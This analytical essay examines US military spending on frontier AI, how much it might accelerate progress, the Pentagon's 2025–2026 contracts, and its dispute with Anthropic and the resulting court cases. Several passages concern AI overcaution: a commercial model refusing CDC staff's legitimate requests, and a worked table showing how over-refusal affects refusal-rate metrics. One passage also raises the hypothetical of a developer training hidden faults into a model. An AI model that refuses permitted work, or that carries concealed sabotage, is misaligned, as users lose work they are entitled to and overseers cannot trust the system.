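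The AI Arsenal looks much bigger when compared with a single developer's spending. Anthropic's third-quarter compute and infrastructure expense works out at about $39 billion a year. The $29.5 billion request is about three-quarters of that, though it would buy equipment that lasts for several years, while Anthropic's figure covers only one. If the Pentagon received the full sum, it could become one of the more important customers for AI hardware, on the scale of a leading developer. Amazon would still be a far larger customer, with plans to spend more than seven times as much this year alone.

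None of these ratios is close to the government's share of the early chip market, and the highest depend on money that Congress seems unlikely to provide. Only the contract ceilings come from signed agreements. With a share that small, OpenAI has reason to refuse any Pentagon demand that would lose it more than about 0.2% of its other sales.

### How much could secret spending add?

Published budgets leave out some military AI spending. The Pentagon gives no public details of the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence, and intelligence agencies do not publish what they pay for models. Defense One (2025) reported that classified programmes as a whole could gain $7.5 billion in research money for fiscal 2026. Unclassified purchases can also be hard to identify, because a contractor may pay for a model and bill the Pentagon for a finished planning tool, which then appears in the accounts as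 ordinary software.

Including classified work, Pentagon spending on AI other than infrastructure could total roughly $22.4 billion at most. That figure combines the $12.5 billion of the fiscal 2027 AI request that is not for infrastructure, the $2.4 billion classified line, and the entire $7.5 billion increase in classified research. It assumes that the Pentagon had not already counted the classified line and that none of the research increase is for aircraft or satellites. If OpenAI and Anthropic received the full $22.4 billion, the Pentagon would account for 19% of their combined revenue.

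That is about three times the 6% in the table, but it unrealistically assumes that Congress grants every request and that Google, xAI and the companies that build command systems get nothing. The real share is probably a few per cent at most. Existing secret contracts also affect this comparison less than they might seem to, because the two companies' revenue already includes any payments from secret customers.

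Anthropic's experience in 2026 is better evidence of the military's share of demand than any budget. After the dispute in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic then earned more in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. Growth that fast could have hidden the loss of a few hundred million dollars in government sales, but it is very unlikely to have hidden the loss of a fifth of the company's business.

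Secret data centres would have to be enormous to change how government spending on computing compares with commercial spending. To account for 20% of the combined spending of the government and the four large companies, the government would need to spend about $185 billion a year. That is a sixth of the Pentagon's regular budget request, and purchases of that size would be difficult to hide from chip makers' investors or electricity suppliers.

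These averages conceal some markets in which the Pentagon is the main customer. Ordinary businesses do not buy attack drones or software to direct swarms of them, and few need a model that runs on a classified network. The Senate draft includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, even without reconciliation money. Lackey notes that most of the new defence technology companies depend on government contracts to repay their investors, although together they receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending. A Pentagon order too small to matter much to OpenAI could decide whether one of these companies survives.

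## Would military demand speed up frontier AI?

Frontier AI, unlike the first chips, has plenty of private customers, so a military order adds to demand that is already growing quickly. How much the order speeds up development depends on its size relative to that demand, and on whether it leads to more chips, power stations and engineers or only takes existing ones away from other customers.

### From market share to time saved

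Suppose that progress depends on cumulative output, as on a learning curve, and that commercial cumulative output grows at a constant rate *g*. After *t* years it is *Q*₀e^(*gt*). If military purchases add a fraction *s*, the total becomes (1 + *s*)*Q*₀e^(*gt*). The industry then reaches any given total, and the cost that goes with it, earlier by

time saved = ln(1 + *s*) / *g* years.

If output doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69.

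| Military purchases relative to commercial output | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 day |
| 4% | 3 weeks |
| 6% | 1 month |
| 19% | 3 months |
| 100% | 1 year |

The 0.2% is the yearly ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement as a share of the company's revenue. The 4% is the AI Arsenal request as a share of the capital spending of four large technology companies. The 19% uses the deliberately high estimate of Pentagon AI spending, which includes secret work but excludes infrastructure.

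The learning rate does not appear in the formula because it doesn't affect when output doubles. A steeper curve lowers the price more with each doubling, which increases the saving on any given day. At the early chips' rate of 23%, adding 4% to cumulative output lowers the price by about 1.5%.

Some of the assumptions behind this estimate favor a larger speedup. It assumes that military purchases double every year along with everyone else's, but a single order that adds 4% to cumulative output this year will add only 2% next year and 1% the year after. It also assumes that military purchases displace no other sales. Finally, it assumes that output doubles yearly, which may be too slow for AI. If output grew tenfold a year, a 4% addition would save six days instead of three weeks.

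The estimate could also be too low. If a company reinvested the money in research that brought in more customers, its growth rate would rise and the lead would keep growing. For example, if output grew 2.08-fold a year instead of doubling, the industry would gain about three weeks every year.

A more serious problem is that commercial growth may depend on earlier military purchases. On Tilton's figures, private purchases alone would have reached the industry's cumulative total for 1964 late in 1965, which suggests that all the earlier military and space orders put the industry only about a year ahead. But without those orders prices would have been higher, and private customers would surely have bought fewer chips. The problem is smaller for AI, because businesses and consumers were paying for ChatGPT well before the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements.

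Experience from use probably explains little of the fall in AI prices, so sales volume may be the wrong measure. But the same formula works for anything that drives progress and grows exponentially, such as computing power or research spending. Military purchases might add more to those than to sales.

### Money for research

A sale can fund research only with the money left after the cost of serving the customer. At the 44% gross margin that PitchBook estimated for Anthropic, OpenAI's Pentagon agreement would leave at most about $44 million a year, the amount Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in ten hours. If Congress granted the full $6.8 billion request for applying AI and one developer received all of it, about $3 billion would be left at that margin, or four weeks of that spending.

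Public money can also lead companies to spend more of their own. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for this effect in 26 industries across the mostly rich countries of the OECD over 23 years. They compared companies' own research spending with government research funding in the same industry and country a year earlier.

Governments do not hand out research money at random, however, and may favour industries that are already growing or prop up ones in trouble. The economists therefore used national swings in military research spending, which mostly follow wars and changes of government, and assigned each industry a fixed share of them. When American military research spending grew after the September 2001 attacks, for example, the aerospace industry could expect a lot more money and textile makers almost none, however well either was doing.

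"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to spend about 5% more of their own money on research the following year. In its data on about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015, a 10% rise in a firm's research subsidies led that firm to spend about 1.2% more of its own money on research.

Converted into money, these results are far apart. They imply $6 of extra private research for each public dollar across the OECD industries, but only €0.85 per euro in the French firms. Some of the gap may arise because firms also respond to their competitors' subsidised research. But the $6 depends heavily on how much larger private research already is. If *e* is the percentage response to a 1% rise in public funding, *R* is private research spending and *S* is government-funded research, then

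extra private research per public dollar = *e* × *R*/*S*.

In American aerospace in 2002, companies spent $5.3 billion of their own money and the government spent $4.3 billion. With *e* at 0.518, each public dollar brought in about 64 cents of company spending. In an industry where companies spent a hundred times as much as the government, the same formula would give $52 per public dollar, which is hard to believe. The percentage response must shrink at some point as the government's share falls, and frontier AI is probably well past that point.

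Even where the estimates do apply, the effect on the wider economy was small. American military research spending rose by a third between 2001 and 2004. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Their evidence also concerns research money, whereas the Pentagon would buy a good deal of its AI as a finished service. As a check on their method, they tested whether other defence procurement went together with more private research and found no link. (In another version of the analysis, the effect of military spending in general was positive, but the statistics behind it were weak.)

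Some studies of purchases are more encouraging. *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*, a doctoral dissertation (Cioaca, 2025), describes a 1988 study of 169 American contractors. The study found that each extra dollar of competitively awarded contracts, for research and production combined, led companies to spend 54 cents more on research. Another study compared US states between 1999 and 2009 and found that private research spending rose by 21 cents for every dollar of purchases the government moved from low-tech to high-tech industries.

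### The promise of later orders

A company may put its own money into a government project because it expects a larger contract later. In 2021 NASA gave SpaceX a $2.9 billion contract to develop a Moon lander and left out Blue Origin, which had worked on the project's first phase. Blue Origin offered to contribute up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in the competition. NASA did not respond to the offer, but two years later it gave Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

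In *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) argue that American agencies often reward the firm that does best at the research stage with a production contract that nobody else can bid for. They matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to 4,520 publicly traded firms between 1980 and 2015.

They faced the same difficulty as Moretti and colleagues, since a promising technology can attract both government and company money. They therefore predicted each firm's contracts from wider changes in government spending, such as changes across its industry. They also compared firms before and after the end of the Cold War, when contracts moved between industries for political reasons. Cioaca reports that an extra $10 million of research contracts led a firm to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research. The firm's scientists published 3% more papers and it employed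 12% more renowned scientists, but did not obtain more patents.

Agencies do not write the promise of later orders into research contracts, so the economists inferred it from where the effect appeared. The effect was limited to early-stage research and concentrated in large firms that could also manufacture the product. Investors also seem to expect later orders. According to Cioaca, the rise in a company's stock market value after it won a research contract averaged 19 times the contract's potential revenue. In *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) link these gains to later production contracts, but only to those awarded without competition, and only when the firm was large or did its own production.

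Frontier AI developers fit this description fairly well. They are large, they run the models they develop, and a successful prototype agreement with the Pentagon can lead to a production order without a new competition. If every $10 million of research contracts led a company to add $5.3 million of its own, as in Cioaca's sample, a programme that directly added 4% to the industry's research would add about 6% in total and save a month instead of three weeks.

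However, a company should only spend its own money in proportion to the prize. Suppose a company expects the winner to receive $6.8 billion a year for five years, again at a 44% gross margin. The prize is then worth about $15 billion before other costs. If extra research raises the company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, that research is worth up to $1.5 billion, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two weeks. Most of that research would also help the company win commercial customers, so the company might well have paid for it anyway.

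The effect has also weakened over time. Belenzon and Cioaca attribute this to agencies increasingly separating research contracts from production contracts. The Pentagon's newer agreements could reverse that for AI, but only if companies believe production orders will follow.

### Guarantees for factories and power stations

A promise to buy can encourage investment even if the buyer never has to keep it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a factory that costs $10 billion. The factory will earn $14 billion if demand for AI stays high but only $2 billion if demand collapses, and the company puts the chance of a collapse at 40%. Expected earnings are $9.2 billion, so the company does not build. If the government promises to buy enough to raise earnings in a collapse to $5 billion, expected earnings rise to $10.4 billion and the factory becomes worth building, though the government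 pays nothing if demand stays high.

This could make a guarantee much more powerful than its cost suggests. But the large technology companies evidently did not need a military guarantee to build data centres. The case for a guarantee is stronger for suppliers that have to invest further ahead, such as builders of power stations. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months. A power station of more than 3 gigawatts has typically taken about five years to build.

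An electricity company might want a customer that will still be paying in fifteen years, and no AI developer can be sure it will be. The Pentagon could in principle be that customer, but annual budgets and one-time requests make it unreliable. A chip maker would be cautious for the same reason, since orders would have to continue through several generations of processor to justify a new plant.

### Data and secrecy

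A government contract can also give a company data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese firms that sold facial-recognition software to the police. These firms need huge numbers of pictures of faces, which police surveillance cameras collect. A firm that used police video to train software for tracking suspects could then adapt the software for shops that wanted to track their customers.

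The economists identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and collected the firms' government contracts and software registrations. They called a police contract data-rich if it came from an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if the area had fewer. They compared how many products firms released before and after their first police contract. Firms in both groups had won police contracts, which helps separate the effect of the data from the effects of the money, prestige and political connections that come with any government contract.

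Over the next three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20% over their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, so the police work did not simply take programmers away from commercial projects. Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but after allowing for fixed differences between firms, the two groups released products at similar rates before the contracts.

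This study is the closest of the four to AI procurement, but it measures the value of data more than the value of government orders. Commercial releases also rose after contracts that gave firms little data, but this does not show how the same firms would have done without police contracts. Product counts are a weak measure of quality, although the result also held for major releases alone.

The Pentagon has data that no company can collect, such as military satellite images and maintenance records for combat aircraft. Some of it might help a general-purpose model, but much of it is secret, and a model trained on secret data would often be secret too. An American developer could probably not sell a shipping company a model trained on classified images, whereas a Chinese shopkeeper can buy software trained on police video.

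Secrecy also limits spillovers from engineers' work. Suppose engineers find a way to halve the cost of running a model on a classified network. The saving spreads quickly if they can use the method for the company's other customers, but if the method is itself classified, the company's other engineers will have to rediscover it. Critics of military research have long made this objection, and the results of Moretti and colleagues only partly answer it. They found that government-funded research in one country led companies in the same industry abroad to do more research too, but suggested this might be because governments require researchers to publish or fund more basic science. Classified AI projects would usually involve neither publication nor basic research.

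### Taking chips, power and engineers from others

The case for faster progress depends on military money paying for something extra. When the inputs are scarce, some of the money only bids up their price (crowding out). Let *e* be the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1%, and *d* the percentage by which other customers cut their purchases. For a fairly small order,

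share of the order that new production fills = *e* / (*e* + *d*).

If a 10% price rise leads manufacturers to make 5% more AI processors and other customers to buy 10% fewer, *e* is 0.5 and *d* is 1. New production then fills only a third of a military order, and the rest comes from processors that other customers would have bought. A purchase equal to 4% of the market adds about 1.3% to total output, which would save one week instead of three.

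If suppliers are already making all they can, *e* is zero and the order adds nothing to supply. This may be nearly true of some inputs in the short run. The higher prices Anthropic paid for short-term compute in 2026 suggest spare capacity was scarce. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons AI growth might fall below its trend.

Over several years, higher prices and firm orders give suppliers a reason to build more, so *e* rises. The same purchase can therefore slow commercial developers at first and help them later. A sudden order for a hundred thousand processors mostly takes them from other buyers, while an order placed years ahead may lead to a new production line. The AI Arsenal looks more like the sudden order because it is a one-time request.

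Researchers are scarce too. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, considers a case where researchers are the only input, so research spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. If spending rises by 10% and the number of researchers cannot change, pay rises by 10% and the amount of research stays the same. One company can still hire more researchers, but only by taking them from another.

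Something like this happened in the Cold War. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found from American survey data that government research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999), which describes his results for 1968 to 1994, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, but civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers did not. Even a computer maker with no government contracts therefore had to pay its electrical engineers more.

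If Goolsbee's correction applied to Cioaca's result, the extra $5.3 million of company spending would represent only about $3.5 million to $4.1 million of additional research. But Moretti and colleagues found much less crowding out of this kind. In their OECD data, the number of research workers rose considerably more than their pay did, perhaps because workers moved in from other industries or countries. (These were simple correlations, and the version designed to show causation was too imprecise to settle the matter.)

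Both results may be right, since ordinary engineers are easier to recruit than engineers with rare skills. Few people have led the training of a frontier model, so AI developers are probably closer to Goolsbee's aeronautical engineers. *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* predicted a serious shortage of scientists within a few years if private research kept growing alongside federal research, as is now happening in AI. Using AI for more of their own research may ease developers' shortage of people, but it would make processors even scarcer.

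These limits also make the evidence for crowding in less applicable to frontier AI. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money might lead companies to do more research by paying for expensive shared facilities, spreading knowledge, or helping firms that cannot borrow. A start-up with a good idea but no laboratory could benefit in all these ways, while a developer that has the money for another data centre but cannot get enough electricity would benefit much less.

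### Three sizes of programme

Purchases at today's level, a funded programme and a crash national project would have very different effects. The table compares them, assuming as before that commercial and military totals both double every year. For the two larger cases, it also assumes that $370 billion, half of the four companies' planned capital spending, is for AI. The last column assumes that new production fills only a third of the military's demand.

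| Case | Military spending per year | Relative to commercial spending | Time saved if all of it is extra | Time saved if a third is extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's purchases | $0.1 billion | 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue | 1 day | 8 hours |
| Funded programme | $46 billion | 12% of AI capital spending | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Crash project | $244 billion | 66% of AI capital spending | 9 months | 3½ months |

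The first row uses the ceiling of a single contract, so total purchases could be several times larger. But even ten contracts of that size would save OpenAI less than two weeks.

The funded programme assumes that Congress approves the whole $46 billion Sovereign AI Infrastructure request every year rather than just once. The programme could matter much more to a single developer than to the industry. The AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion of equipment, spread over four years of use, would be worth about $7.4 billion a year. If the Pentagon let Anthropic use all of it, the company would have about 19% more compute, which might save it three months. The whole frontier would advance only if the developer that received the machines was already at or near the lead.

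The $244 billion comes from Berg and Ho, who asked in July 2025 what an American "AI Manhattan Project" could achieve. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output, or about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's spending at the height of Apollo was 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

One estimate assumes that the government spends the Apollo amount every year for three years, then uses all the processors together for 100 days to train one model. It also assumes that 20% of the money goes to things other than hardware, that processors do 30% more work per dollar each year, and that the training uses 40% of the machines' full speed. Under these assumptions, the training run would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

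A second method was based on taking over the processors that American companies were already on course to buy from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Those processors would be equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100s and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The headline estimate, which lies between the two methods' results, is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend.

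Power did not look like an obstacle to them. The machines would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but electricity companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first. (The law can move a project to the front of the queue for turbines or chips, but someone else then has to wait.)

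Private spending plans quickly overtook Berg and Ho's cost estimate. Three years of the crash project would cost $732 billion, while the four companies planned to spend about $740 billion in 2026 alone. Even if only half of that is for AI, they would be spending about one and a half times as much per year as the project. Private developers were also planning large sites by mid-2025. Berg and Ho put the plans for Abilene, Texas, at 3.4 gigawatts and those for Homer City, Pennsylvania, at 4.5 gigawatts, though they warn that both were changing.

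Most of the two-year gain would come from combining competing companies' machines in one training run, rather than from extra money. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year was roughly what Nvidia's American customers were on course to spend. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move it forward by about a year. The time-shift formula gives a similar figure. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 4.5-fold increase saves ln 4.5 / ln 4, or 1.1 years.

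The gain in ability would be smaller than the gain in compute, because models also improve through better algorithms, which would not automatically arrive sooner. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months (a 2.8-fold cut each year), compute and algorithms together would improve about 11-fold a year. A 4.5-fold increase in compute would then save seven months, rather than the thirteen it would save if only compute were improving.

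Pooling is also an extreme form of crowding out. Processors that spend 100 days training the government's model cannot answer customers' requests or run competitors' experiments, and some of those experiments would have led to better algorithms. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the project's effect on prices and the difficulty of getting chips if the project began during a war over Taiwan. Some work also has to be done in order, however large the budget. Engineers have to test a new design at intermediate sizes before a huge run, and Berg and Ho suggest this may be partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

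A crash project could still produce one very large model sooner than the market would, though its advantage would be smaller now than in 2025 because companies have increased their own spending so much. It is much less clear that AI as a whole would improve faster.

### Rivalry between states

Military purchases might affect other governments more than they affect the technology. From a Pentagon request for tens of billions of dollars, Chinese officials can infer that their American counterparts expect AI to decide wars, and they may ask for more money in response. American officials can then cite the Chinese programme in their next request.

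Arguments for a crash project already rely on this kind of reasoning. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to human-level general AI. *IV. The Project*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that by about 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking for such a project and would probably believe that China had begun a formidable effort of its own.

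A small model shows how spending could build up. Suppose that each government adds *r* dollars to its AI budget for every dollar that the other adds. If the United States begins with an extra *x* dollars, the two countries together end up spending

*x* / (1 − *r*)

more. With *r* at 0.5, an American increase of $10 billion grows to about $13.3 billion, China adds about $6.7 billion, and the total is $20 billion. If chips and engineers are scarce, much of that money goes into higher prices and pay. The two governments would then be more afraid of each other without having much better AI, and each might put systems into use before its engineers had finished testing them.

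One reply is that the rivalry would continue without military contracts. Chinese officials can see what American commercial models do, and would want to match them even if the Pentagon bought nothing. China's government also has its own reasons to buy AI. The police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied were for watching people inside China, and the number of AI contracts had risen steadily since 2013.

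Another reply is that a rival's response can itself speed up the technology, because the rival builds factories and trains engineers who would not otherwise have worked on AI. This has some support from Moretti and colleagues, who found that government-funded research in one country led to more private research in others. But most of the countries in their data were allies that traded freely, and the effect probably came more from shared knowledge than from fear.

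The first reply seems right at today's level of purchases. A $200 million ceiling is unlikely to alarm the Chinese government, which can already see hundreds of billions of dollars going into American data centres. A crash project would be different, because the US government would take control of the country's AI processors for one purpose. Chinese planners could see that from the construction sites and the missing commercial capacity, but they would have to guess what the model could do and would have good reason to assume the worst.

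## What the Pentagon asks of AI models

For more than a year, the public knew little about the Pentagon's agreements with AI developers beyond the press releases. In September 2026 The Intercept, a news site, published more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials had blacked out large parts, but the rest shows some of what the military wanted from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI when it signed agreements with them in July 2025.

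### The 2025 prototype agreements

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". When it announced the awards, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) emphasised "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question.

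These terms are closer to performance specifications than to design specifications.

All four agreements also provide for the companies and the military to share information. An intelligence analyst could, for example, show engineers which reports a model keeps misreading, and the engineers could tell officers what the next model will be able to do. What the engineers learn might influence later models even if nobody orders a change, although secrecy limits how much of it they can use elsewhere.

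The contracts also scheduled "risk forecasting" exercises, in which the companies would predict dangers from their own future models. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an excerpt published by the AI Now Institute, the institute's chief scientist Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest. She wants independent experts to assess the risks. But only the companies know much about models they haven't released, so an independent assessor would still need their help.

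### "Minimal refusal rates"

AI models sometimes refuse requests, usually because their developers trained them not to give certain kinds of help, and these refusals can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

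*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that calls for a special version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government both signed a version of P00003 on 6 February 2026.

OpenAI says it rejected the clause when the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, and that the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed. The government has been less consistent. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document containing the clause was the final, signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested that there had been a mix-up.

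OpenAI could be right, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. Either way, by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for the clause.

It was also a poor way to specify a model, unless the blacked-out text defines the rate more carefully. Suppose staff send 100,000 requests and 500 are improper, such as an employee asking for help spying on a former spouse.

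| Hypothetical model | Legitimate requests refused | Improper requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 995 of 99,500 | 450 of 500 | 1.4% |
| Well adjusted | 100 of 99,500 | 450 of 500 | 0.6% |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Most buyers would prefer a model that refuses only improper requests, but a model that refuses nothing has the lowest overall refusal rate. A better specification would limit refusals of legitimate requests and set a separate standard for how the model handles improper requests.

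### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce the rules.

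In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

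Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the second threat's premise that it is essential.

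Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

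#### The arguments

The Pentagon's case rests on who should decide. Congress and elected officials set the limits on what the military may do, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will be available. Michael stated that in a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Nobody would want to settle a contract question by telephone during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. (Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government.)

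Anthropic replied that it knew Claude's weaknesses better than its customer did. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans' privacy. It also said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

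The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under the first of the two laws, that means a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The government backed away from this claim in court. Once installed, the models do not change, Anthropic cannot access them, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use.

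Anthropic could in theory train a future model to have faults that tests would miss. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that could help find security flaws, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

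#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear cases under one of the laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misapplied the law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

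The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing what it saw as a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). On 25 September the court rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one.

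The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The second law covers attempts to "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean control skilfully, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that under the majority's reading a supplier could become a security risk by enforcing contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

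CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. CCIA is a technology industry association that had backed Anthropic in the case, but the worry seems reasonable. A company that offers the Pentagon restrictive terms now risks exclusion as a security threat, when previously it risked only losing the sale.

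The decisions conflict less than they seem to on the meaning of "supply chain risk", because the courts applied different laws, but they do conflict on the Constitution. Judge Lin found violations of free speech and due process, while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits. The second designation stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

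The Pentagon moved classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. In September, Michael said that about 90% of this work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer can change from month to month.

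### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but says it kept bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions about people.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains how the company plans to enforce these limits. The Pentagon can use the models only through a cloud service, which OpenAI protects with its own filters and can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help run the system. The company says it will not supply models without safety training or install models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field or on a vehicle.

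Anthropic's contract set firm limits on military use, but the company had no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI accepted more flexible contract terms but kept filters that could block a request, so by its own account it had more practical control than Anthropic ever had. This makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon objected simply to a supplier having control. It may have objected more to a company openly claiming the right to refuse.

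OpenAI's limits have gaps, however. The original weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says later policy changes would not weaken it, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. After criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. The word "intentionally" could still allow the system to be used on Americans' information that the military collects while looking for something else. Cloud-only access is also a weaker barrier than it sounds, because a drone with a working radio link can take orders from a distant data centre.

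Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to employees, while OpenAI wrote that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Neither was neutral, since the two companies are rivals.

### Pressure beyond the contract

A developer that earns about 0.2% of its revenue from the Pentagon can afford to refuse most of the Pentagon's demands, but Hegseth's announcement threatened far more of its revenue. If companies with military contracts had to stop buying from the developer, it could lose their business as well as the Pentagon's.

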